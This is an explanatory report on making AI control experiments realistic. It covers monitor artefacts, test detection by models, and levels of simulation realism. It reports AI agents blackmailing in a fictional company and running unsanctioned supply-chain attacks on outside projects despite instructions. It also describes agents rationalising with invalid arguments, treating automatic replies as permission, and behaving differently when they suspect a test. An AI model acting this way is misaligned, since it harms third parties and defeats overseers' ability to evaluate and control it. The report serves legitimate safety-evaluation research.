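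The attacks were unusual too, with three machines receiving 85 of them in the 1998 test and most of the simulated computers facing nothing worse than a scan. A developer could have improved a system's score by having it ignore all but those three. McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing this, but he argued that the experimenters had the burden of showing that the artificial setting didn't affect the outcome, and that they could have done so with a pilot study.

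McHugh raised doubts but did not measure how much they mattered. He also thought the evaluation was the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison and was worth criticising for that reason.

#### A detector that should not have worked

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested the suspicion by building a detector so crude that it "could not possibly work". It examines one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the packet that opens each incoming connection. During training, it records the values that occur. Afterwards, it raises an alarm when an unrecorded value appears, unless another new value appeared in the past minute.

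They tried different bytes on the tuning data and ran the promising ones on the test data. The best version read the third byte of the sender's internet address. It detected 79 of the 177 attacks visible in the traffic they used, or 45 per cent, with 43 false alarms. That would have made it competitive with the best systems in the original evaluation.

The sender's address worked as a sign of an attack because the simulation had so few senders. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the two attack-free weeks, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses in traffic they recorded at their own university department's server, and new ones kept appearing. A public web server receives visits from strangers all day, so an unfamiliar address is very weak evidence of an attack.

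Another artefact came from the laboratory's equipment. Every packet carries a counter called "time to live", which each router reduces by one. The laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different physical machines, and the counter in many attack packets was one lower than in ordinary packets. A detector that used only this counter caught 24 attacks with four false alarms.

According to Mahoney and Chan, the simulated attacks were mostly accurate, and the ordinary traffic around them was the larger problem. Web requests in the simulation named only five versions of one browser family, whereas real requests named 807 different programs and sometimes contained misspelled headings. Nearly anything slightly odd about an attack stood out against such uniform traffic. Researchers who check only their staged attacks for telltale traces would miss this problem, because the same attack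 may look ordinary on a busier network.

#### What happened when they added real traffic

Mahoney and Chan kept the simulated attacks and added real traffic from the university server, one hour for each hour of simulation. They shifted the real packets' timestamps so that the packets seemed to arrive during the simulation. They also adjusted some detectors and some of the data so that no detector could treat the real and simulated traffic separately. For instance, they removed rules about connection types absent from the real traffic.

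The table gives the number of attacks detected out of 177. The last two columns show Mahoney and Chan's judgements of whether each detection had a plausible reason. An unfamiliar address is a plausible reason to suspect somebody logging in to a private account, but not somebody visiting a public website.

| Detector | Simulated traffic only | With real traffic added | Plausible detections before | Plausible detections after |
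|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 41 | 61 | 27 |
| LERAD | 87 | 30 | 49 | 25 |
| One byte of the sender's address | 79 | 0 | not assessed | none |
| PHAD | 51 | 23 | 31 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| SPADE | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every detector lost more than half its detections. The five serious detectors stayed in the same order, which fits the general rule that rankings change less than absolute rates. But the one-byte detector would have come third on the simulated traffic, ahead of three systems that beat it once the real traffic was present.

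The number of plausible detections also fell, from 49 to 25 for LERAD, so the artefacts can't account for the whole decline. Each detector had a fixed allowance of false alarms (100 for most, 200 for SPADE). Real traffic used it up faster, so the researchers had to set a stricter threshold, which also excluded some good detections. A control experiment with an audit budget has the same problem. If ordinary work is more varied than the harmless runs in the experiment, auditors will spend more time on it and have less for attacks.

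Mahoney and Chan's results are limited by their real traffic, which came from one server and was recorded a few years after the simulation, so some differences reflect newer software. That traffic also contained attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests, so the detectors may have learned to treat some attacks as normal. With only one real server, they couldn't test whether the address of the machine under attack was an artefact too. They had also written four of the five serious detectors themselves, but this makes the result more credible, because they were reporting that their own systems had scored too well.

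They expected the artefacts to matter less to systems that look for known attack patterns than to systems that learn what is normal and flag departures from it. In a control experiment, a monitor trained on staged runs is probably more exposed to such artefacts than one that simply follows written instructions, because training rewards it for using any difference between attacks and harmless work.

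#### The data remained in use

Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) noted in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* that researchers still used the data widely even though they knew about its artefacts. Their own general network exploration tool easily exposed many of these artefacts and also found extreme variation over time. Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021) described a continuing debate about research based on these "old and overused" data sets in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*. Researchers had few alternatives they could share, and a common data set at least let them compare their systems with earlier ones.

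Conflicting results remain common in intrusion detection. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes three careful comparisons that each rank a different type of algorithm first. In one, the winner scored 99.9 per cent and its rivals 98. Le argues that the simplest explanation is that the studies ran their tests differently, which can change a score by more than the gap between the algorithms. A developer who picks a monitor because it leads by two points on one set of staged attacks could likewise be mistaking an effect of the test setup for a better monitor.

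### The dispute over simulated viruses

Antivirus researchers had been arguing about simulated attacks since the early 1990s. They mainly criticised the Rosenthal Utilities, which included the virus simulator whose false premise AMTSO criticised. In the mid-1990s, the antivirus researcher Sarah Gordon argued against using simulators in product tests. AMTSO reports that she also objected to educational simulators, whose dramatic effects gave users false expectations of how viruses behave. She thought the EICAR test file had made simulated viruses unnecessary in testing.

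In 2000, the antivirus researcher Joe Wells sent an open letter to the technology publisher CNET, which had used simulated viruses to compare products. According to Help Net Security's *We Will Find the Way …*, 19 prominent members of the antivirus community co-signed it. The letter argued that such a test "inverts the test results". A simulated virus is not a virus, so the test penalises products that correctly ignore it and rewards products that wrongly report an infection.

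CNET continued to use the Rosenthal Utilities, and nearly two years later it published a scathing review of NOD32, ESET's antivirus product. Virus Bulletin's *Outraged of Slovakia* (2002) points out that NOD32 had a solid record of detecting every virus in the magazine's own tests, which used real viruses then in circulation. The contrast between the simulated and real tests is striking, but it concerns one product, and the tests differed in more than the viruses.

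#### Ransomware simulators

Harley (2017) complained in *The (testing) world turned upside down* that testers had returned to using simulation to compare products, along with other practices that the industry had long discouraged. He was writing for ESET, which has an interest in how people test its products, but his technical argument doesn't depend on that.

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. A simulator can't responsibly encrypt a user's own files, so it creates new ones and encrypts those. In a companion article, WeLiveSecurity's *Simulation dissimulation exasperation* (2017), Harley objects that this omits what makes ransomware malicious, which is that it encrypts existing files without their owner's permission. Plenty of legitimate programs encrypt files, including Microsoft Word when a user sets a password. A good security product might therefore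 stop real ransomware and correctly ignore the simulator.

Harley sees only two ways for a product to catch simulated malware every time. It can treat every operation that might be malicious as suspicious, which would cause many false alarms, or it can recognise the simulator itself. A vendor whose product recognises the simulator avoids a bad review without protecting anyone from ransomware. Harley doesn't report how products that passed a simulator performed against real ransomware, so he explains why the scores might mislead but doesn't show by how much.

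#### Checking that a product is switched on

The EICAR file shows whether a product is switched on, and AMTSO offers similar checks for individual product features. Harley points out that these checks work because much of the industry has agreed to recognise them. No such agreement covers ransomware simulators, so they are less reliable even for this basic check. If a product doesn't react to a simulator, the user can't tell whether the product is switched off or has correctly classified the simulator as harmless.

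AMTSO also considers it debatable whether simulated malware can ever be realistic enough for a detection test without being malware. Writing new malware for tests is just as contentious. AMTSO's *Issues Involved in Creation of Samples* (2009) sets out the arguments on both sides and leaves readers to decide.

The same division of purposes would suit control experiments. Before a run, researchers can use an obviously fake theft to check that the monitor is working, but they should leave that theft out of the catch rate.

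### How to check for telltale traces

#### Separate the marker from the attack

The most direct check is to put the marker into some harmless runs and take it out of some attacks. At the freight company, the agent might have a legitimate reason to read the example-style key, such as confirming that the billing program can find it. If the monitor raises an alarm, it is reacting to the marker and not to a theft. These invented results continue the earlier example:

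| | Marker present | Marker absent |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts the monitor flags, out of 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Harmless runs the monitor flags, out of 100 | 80 | 2 |

In the original experiment, the marker appeared in every theft and no harmless run, so the researchers would have reported that the monitor caught 90 per cent of thefts with a 2 per cent false alarm rate. The full table shows that the monitor can barely tell a theft from harmless work when both contain the marker.

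Researchers need to test both harmless runs with the odd key and attacks without it. A monitor might ignore the key in ordinary work but treat it as decisive when the agent also contacts an outside machine. The harmless runs would then look fine, and only the attacks without the key would show that the monitor relies on it.

Uetz and colleagues recommend changing one variable at a time, which is difficult with an AI agent because it may attack differently on every run. Researchers can avoid this variation by editing the record of a finished run and giving the monitor both the original and the edited version. They have to make each change everywhere it applies, including in file names and the agent's written reasoning, or the edited record will contradict itself. This method works for a monitor that reads records after the run. If the monitor can block actions during the run, its decisions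 change what the agent does next, so researchers have to repeat the whole run many times with each version.

An agent's behaviour can reveal a fake attack, just as a marker string can. In Redwood's Ctrl-Z study, few ordinary tasks used the internet, so internet use was a telltale sign. The remedy is to add harmless tasks that also use it. Anthropic's sleeper agents may have been so easy to detect because their training was artificial, in which case the sign was inside the model.

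#### Train a deliberately simple classifier

Researchers can remove only the markers they have thought of. To look for others, they can train a simple program to separate attacks from harmless runs using only surface features, such as the length of the run, the endings of server names, the number of files opened and the time of day. These features shouldn't indicate what the agent was doing. Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector is an extreme version of this check.

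If half of the runs are attacks, random guessing classifies about 50 per cent of runs correctly. If a classifier gets 85 per cent right from server names and run length, the attack runs differ from the others in a way that researchers need to explain. They should test the classifier on scenarios it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it may memorise the server names in each scenario.

A high score from the classifier shows that a shortcut exists, but the monitor may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to remove the feature and have the monitor score the runs again. Some surface differences are part of the attack itself. A data theft has to send data somewhere, so an extra network connection is a fair clue, but a server name that ends in ".test" is not. Mahoney and Chan wrote down their criteria for such decisions and admitted that the criteria were somewhat subjective.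 A low score is only mildly reassuring, because the monitor may react to a feature that nobody gave the classifier.

#### Compare with real records

How closely a staged attack has to resemble a real one depends on what the safeguard examines. Uetz and colleagues give the example of a detector that reads packet contents but ignores their timing. Unrealistic timing does not affect a test of that detector, but it would spoil a test of one that uses timing. Researchers should therefore list what the safeguard receives, then compare those features in staged and recorded attacks.

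Few attacks by AI agents have been recorded. Anthropic's 2026 incidents include only seven runs. If a monitor caught six of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to nearly 100 per cent, and even that range assumes the seven are a random sample of real attacks, which they aren't. OpenAI's incident involved about 700 agents, but they shared messages and pursued the same target, so they provide much less evidence than 700 separate attacks would. These records are more useful for finding features that staged attacks lack than for estimating a catch rate.

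Records of ordinary work are much easier to get, because companies that use agents produce them every day. The DARPA case suggests that they may also be more valuable, since most of the artefacts in that case came from ordinary traffic that was too clean. The freight company could remove personal data from records of its agents' real work, mix in its staged thefts, and see how many the monitor still catches within the same audit budget.

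But mixing can introduce a new artefact. If the staged thefts take place at an invented company and the harmless records come from a real one, the invented name appears only in attacks. Mahoney and Chan had a similar problem with SPADE, because all their real traffic went to one server that didn't exist in the simulation. They randomly reassigned that traffic among the four simulated machines that the attacks targeted. The freight company would have to use the same names, software and record format in both sets of runs, then retrain the simple classifier on the mixture.

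## Does the agent behave differently when it thinks the attack is not real?

The flaws that reveal a staged attack to a monitor can reveal it to the agent too. The freight company's agent might notice that the customer database has no history and that the receiving machine sends the same reply to everything. It may conclude that the customers don't exist, or that somebody is judging its behavior.

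An unconvincing setup can bias the measured attack rate in either direction. If the agent suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may leave the key alone even though it would steal it in ordinary use, which makes the rate too low. The rate can also be too high, because an agent that believes nothing is real may take the key on the grounds that nobody can be hurt, even though it would refuse at a real company.

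In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) use "simulation awareness" for an agent's belief that its environment is artificial, and reserve "evaluation awareness" for the suspicion that its conduct is being tested. An agent can have either without the other. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, also counts them separately. Some of its agents noticed that the clock advanced with each tool call, but never treated the people or data around them as made up.

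In a control experiment, the agent is told to attack, so doubting that the attack is real mainly affects how hard it tries and how well it hides. An agent that thinks the company is imaginary may not try to hide its thefts, and the monitor would then catch more of them than it would in real use. Most of the evidence is about whether agents are willing to attack, so it is only indirectly relevant to effort and hiding.

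### How well can models recognise a test?

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

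*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores for 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The paper also found two faults in the earlier method. First, a set of questions that works well on one model can understate another's ability by up to 0.08. Second, all the models compared tended to see transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so some apparent test recognition may be a reaction to writing style.

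These scores measure what a model can do when asked, but an agent in the middle of a task may never consider the question. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45 per cent of the time.

A model can also register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. In every model, a simple classifier could use the internal activations to separate benchmark questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the two measures were only weakly correlated across prompts (below 0.19). An agent's silence is therefore poor evidence that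 it noticed nothing. The internal signal is uncertain too, because the classifier may have detected differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and conversations.

Developers already face this problem. According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, cited by Li and colleagues, stated awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of another leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

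### Why is a stated belief weak evidence?

In Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment (Lynch et al., 2025), models had a chance to commit blackmail in a fictional company. They did so much more often when they said the scenario was real than when they said it was a test.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models control robots, found a smaller difference in the same direction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But suspicion didn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a simulated evaluation, then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

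A difference like this can arise even if the belief has no effect. Suppose the freight company's agent plans carefully in 50 runs and hastily in another 50. In the careful runs, it mentions a test 40 times and steals the key 10 per cent of the time. In the hasty runs, it mentions a test 10 times and steals the key 60 per cent of the time. Within each group, the theft rate is the same whether or not the agent mentions a test.

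| | Careful runs | Hasty runs | Thefts | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent mentions a test | 40 | 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 20% |
| Agent doesn't mention a test | 10 | 40 | 1 + 24 = 25 | 50% |

Suspicion appears to cut thefts by more than half, but careful planning accounts for the whole difference.

The statement may also be an excuse made after the decision. Anthropic suspected this of its models after their incidents, and AISI tested it by replaying Mythos 5's attack on a public software project. A long-running agent carries forward a summary of its earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the attack.

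After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. Even when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all of them Claude models, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

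Models often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue, whereas ordinary mistakes would probably have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion.

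OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made similar errors in tests reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The model declared a file's fingerprint fake for supposedly having 63 characters instead of 64, but the fingerprint did have 64.

AISI's replays were themselves run in a simulation, so some of the attacks may have happened because a model sensed that it was in one. The researchers left Astra out of the replays for this reason.

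### What happens when researchers change the belief?

Experiments that give different agents different information avoid the problem of careful and hasty runs. In *HarvestBench* (2026), agents play a game in which they can avoid running over animals, but doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. The researchers told some agents that this was an evaluation and that their actions were being recorded. This reduced the rate at which a Claude Sonnet model killed animals from 19 to 10 per cent, but did not significantly change a Claude Haiku model's rate. Telling agents that the score included the treatment of animals had a much larger effect, reducing both models' rates to below 1 per cent.

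*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, began every prompt with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the bias, with almost all the models becoming less biased and mentioning evaluation more often. However, such a note may do more than make a model believe it is being evaluated, because the model could also read it as a request to be careful.

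Telling models that the consequences are real has less consistent effects. *VirtualCrime* (2026) questioned models about logs of simulated crimes, in some cases after telling them that a user carries out the models' plans in the real world. When the strongest version of that claim was combined with a statement about responsibility, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate rose from 4.5 to 73.2 per cent. Six models from other developers never refused.

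The models' stated beliefs don't explain this pattern. Sonnet 4.5 almost never rated the claim as credible, yet its answers changed. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the strongest claim in 94.5 per cent of runs but refused in none of them. Refusing to answer questions is also very different from refusing to attack.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) varied whether an agent's actions would have any effect, and found that this changed unsanctioned behaviour only slightly. The paper takes this as some evidence that the models respond less to consequences than to whatever stands out in the story, but warns that its cues were subtle and the models may not have noticed them.

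A more direct method is to alter the model's internal activations. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) identified an activation pattern associated with awareness of being tested, then strengthened or weakened it. Strengthening the pattern turned a refusal into compliance with a harmful request in one example, and weakening it did the same in another. These are individual cases, but they show that researchers can't assume a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

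#### Both biases in one evaluation

AISI's larger evaluation may contain both errors. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Another model simulated every tool's replies, so no attack could reach anyone.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Runs in which the model stated that tool results were fabricated |
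|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Astra's rate may be too high, because it nearly always stated, correctly, that the tool results were invented. The rates for the newer Claude models may be too low, because those models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. AISI can't tell how much of their improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5's zero doesn't prove good conduct either, because when it didn't go through with an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, not harm or scope.

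### Signs of wear

Malware analysts have dealt with a version of this problem for many years. They run suspicious programs in a sandbox to see what the programs do, so some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and hides its malicious behavior if it finds any. Analysts can hide the signs of a virtual machine, but *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani et al., 2017) pointed out another kind of clue. A computer that somebody uses accumulates traces such as browsing history and leftover files, which a newly built sandbox lacks.

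AI agents also notice signs that a setting is simulated. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of life support in a simulated habitat. In early trials, the agents worked out that it was a simulation. The equipment readings on the first watch were all zero because the plant had never run. The sensor clocks had also started from zero, and the sensors had placeholder names. The researchers then ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agents arrived and gave the sensors realistic names, among other fixes. After that, the agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports, though the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the agents believed it was real.

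The freight company's researchers could likewise give the billing program years of edits, some abandoned repair requests and a log full of old errors. The program's clock should keep running while the agent thinks. These details have to agree, since an agent can compare the log with the edits.

Contradictions are especially likely when a language model invents the tool replies. Souly and colleagues gave their simulating model tools for calculations it tended to get wrong, such as file fingerprints, and had it go back and correct a reply when the agent spotted an error. Astra still found a genuine bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs.

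Making the test environment more realistic won't remove all of an agent's suspicion. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A well-informed agent could therefore suspect a test from the task alone, even in a convincing environment.

The comparison with malware is also limited, because an agent that detects a simulation may behave better or worse than it would if it thought the attack was real. Malware that detects a sandbox usually hides its worst behaviour, so analysts know that their tests are likely to understate the danger. Researchers testing agents can't correct their results by assuming that the agent would behave worse in a real attack.

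### What do missing safeguards do to behaviour?

A test can also differ from real use because researchers have switched off the safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous commands limits what an agent can accomplish, and the agent may never detect that the filter is missing. Standing instructions instead influence what the agent tries to do.

When OpenAI gave agents on ExploitGym the software and standing instructions of a commercial product, attacks outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of the baseline rate. The instructions may explain the drop. The product's instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, whereas the baseline agents had only the short, generic instructions that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

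OpenAI says only that the rate "can" drop this far, so the figure may describe the best case. The figure is also a ratio, so if the baseline rate was 40 per cent, the new rate would be below 0.4 per cent, which might still mean several attacks in a thousand runs. OpenAI calls the product ChatGPT in one passage of its report and Codex, its coding tool, in another.

OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the comparison can't show which mattered. The instructions may have worked by setting clear rules or by making the setting look like ordinary use. Either way, tests with bare instructions are a poor guide to how often a product's agents would attack. They are more relevant to companies that build their own agents and give them little instruction.

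The freight company's researchers should therefore keep the working agent's instructions and software, and add the order to steal the key. If they replace everything with a short attack prompt, the agent's ordinary work may look different from the real agent's, and the monitor could react to that difference.

### What should researchers tell the agent?

Telling the agent that it is in a simulation is honest if it's true. This suits a control experiment, where the researchers want the strongest attack the agent can produce. But it makes the results useless for estimating how willing the agent is to attack, and it may encourage careless attacks that are easy to catch. It also becomes dangerous if containment fails, as it did for Anthropic, because the agent then has a reason to treat real people outside the experiment as part of the simulation.

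If researchers don't tell the models whether the attack is real, each model will reach its own conclusion, which complicates comparisons. In AISI's evaluation, Astra usually treated its tool results as invented and most of the other models rarely did, so a ranking of the eight models partly reflects how good each was at spotting the simulation.

A convincing setting gives the best evidence about what an agent would do in ordinary use. It also takes the most work, and researchers have to repeat that work as models get better at finding flaws in the setting. They can never confirm that the agent was convinced, since it may have doubts that it doesn't write down.

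Researchers can run the same attacks with several briefings and report the result for each. If the monitor catches 70 per cent of thefts whether the agent is told that the company is simulated, told nothing, or given a more realistic setting, the agent's beliefs probably don't affect that result much. If the catch rate falls from 70 to 40 per cent in the realistic setting, the lower figure is safer to rely on.

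Any briefing can include a scope statement. Souly and colleagues added one line to their instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most, its most serious attacks then occurred in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50.

#### Honesty towards the model

Researchers can create a realistic setting without lying to the agent. They can invent a company and let the agent draw its own conclusions, without assuring it that the customers are real. Such assurances may not work anyway, since GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Claude models almost never found them credible in *VirtualCrime*.

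False assurances could also do damage later. If transcripts of these tests reach training data, models may learn that people who say "this is real" are usually running a test. A deployed agent that receives a genuine warning might then ignore it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models already mention being in a simulation during real use. This practical objection holds whether or not a lie can wrong a model, which is still unsettled.

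A reasonable rule would be to avoid false statements about safety, permission and consequences unless the experiment can't work without them, and to record every exception.

#### A supposedly offline task with a decoy network

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes a test that would need such an exception. It would recreate Anthropic's mistake in a safe form. The task description would say that the environment is offline, but the agent could reach a decoy network that the researchers control and that has no route to outside systems. The right response is to notice the contradiction, stop and report it.

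Raftari would measure how often agents do this, how often they take unauthorised actions, and how long they take to commit the first one. The timing matters because an agent may stop only after it has got into a system. Google says its Gemini model stopped in all three cases where it got into real organisations' systems during tests in May 2026. For comparison, other agents would get either an accurate description of an open network or a task they should decline at once. Researchers would write down the authorised behaviour and the stopping rules in advance.

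The proposal has one author and no results yet. Its main difficulty is that the decoy is itself fake, so an agent might correctly recognise it, decide that nobody can be hurt and carry on. The researchers couldn't distinguish this from recklessness. They could remove much of the ambiguity by instructing every agent to stop and report any unexpected connection, whether or not it looks real. An agent that carried on would then be disobeying, whatever it believed about the network.

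## How much realism is worth its risk?

Researchers can stage the theft at the freight company as a few paragraphs of text, as an attack on the working company, or as something in between. More realism lets them test what they would otherwise have to assume, but it usually gives the agent more to damage.

### Six levels of realism

The table runs from the safest level to the riskiest.

| Level | What researchers set up | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
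|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only scenario | A written description of the company; the agent writes what it would do | Does the agent refuse, and can it describe a sensible plan? | Could it carry out the plan? |
| Simulated tools | The agent issues commands, and a language model invents the replies | Which forbidden acts does the agent attempt? | Would those acts succeed? |
| Mock services | Programs that imitate the database and the receiving machine | Can the agent complete the theft, and does the monitor notice? | Could it exploit flaws in the real database software? |
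| Sealed cyber range | Real operating systems and programs on an invented network with no way out | Does the attack work against real software? | Would it work on this company's network? |
| Copy of a real system | The company's own software and settings, cut off from the original | Do this company's technical safeguards stop the theft? | How would employees and outside services react? |
| Live system with approval | The working system; a person approves each step that reaches outside | Do outside services respond as the imitations did? | How often would the agent succeed if nobody checked its steps? |

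The order is only a rough guide to risk, since a badly sealed range can do more harm than a closely supervised live test. A copy can also contain live components that the researchers didn't mean to include. If they copy the billing program along with its settings file, the key in that file still opens the real database. Some copies, known as digital twins, keep exchanging data with the original system, and Singh and colleagues warn that this connection may give attackers more to target.

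AISI's Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it had built by December 2026, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI planted no route into the research systems and ran the tests with the internet off. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range therefore showed that the newer models can find and exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, at least with their safeguards off.

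The result is less informative about working companies, and it can't be used to estimate how often attacks on ordinary companies would succeed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to an attack. It also had no real users or cloud services. AISI turned off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well with nested virtual machines, and a network fault gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. These differences mostly made the attack easier. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

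### What the GPT-6 Astra simulation established

In September 2026, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that used simulated tools. Souly and colleagues gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges and watched for supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim gets from someone else. Without being asked to, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters meant to block this activity, and every attack took place inside the simulation.

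The simulation was realistic enough for AISI's purpose, which was to find out what the models would attempt. It showed that Astra attempted and completed these attacks more often than its predecessors. A live test would have taught AISI much the same thing while putting strangers at risk.

A language model wrote the replies of the simulated programmers whom Astra was trying to deceive, so their acceptance of malicious code in a "completed" attack is poor evidence that real programmers would accept it. When Mythos 5 tried a similar attack on a real project during AISI's July tests, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the project's maintainer (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*). A simulation includes such a bystander only if the simulating model generates one.

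The simulation also couldn't establish how often Astra would attack real projects. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results and concludes only that the model might behave this way outside a simulation.

Even within simulations, the attack rate depends heavily on the exercise and the instructions. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes earlier AISI results from OpenAI's system card for Astra. The model pursued attacks on outside projects in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade internet use, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent) when they forbade it.

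OpenAI's announcement of Astra ranked the two models the other way round, reporting that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had. Both results can be correct if the tests put the models in different situations. AISI's figures support the claim that Astra is more likely than Sol to launch these attacks in exercises like AISI's, but not the broader claim that Astra behaves worse.

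Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Because instructing an agent to ask isn't enough, the person approving a live test needs direct control of the connection, so that nothing leaves until they release it.

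### Calibrating one level against the next

Realistic tests are slow and expensive as well as risky. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Researchers can do most of their runs at a cheaper level of realism if they first calibrate it by running the same tasks there and at a neighbouring level. They can then use the difference to correct the results from the cheaper level.

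Suppose the freight company's researchers write 100 versions of the theft and run each one with simulated tools and again with mock services. These are invented results:

| | Succeeds with mock services | Fails with mock services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with simulated tools | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Fails with simulated tools | 3 | 67 | 70 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The theft succeeds 30 per cent of the time with simulated tools and 18 per cent with mock services. The simplest correction is to multiply later simulated results by 18/30, or 0.6. If a new safeguard cuts the simulated rate to 10 per cent, the corrected estimate is 6 per cent.

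The table allows a better correction. Half the thefts that worked in the simulation also worked with mock services, as did 3 of the 70 that failed in the simulation (about 4.3 per cent). With the new safeguard, the estimate is therefore:

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.043 ≈ 0.089, or about 9 per cent.

The two methods differ most when the simulated rate falls to zero. Multiplying by 0.6 then gives zero, whereas the better method still gives a theft success rate of about 4 per cent, because some attacks work only with the more realistic services. That estimate is based on 3 successes in 70, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 per cent. Researchers should also repeat each task several times at each level, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time for reasons unrelated to realism.

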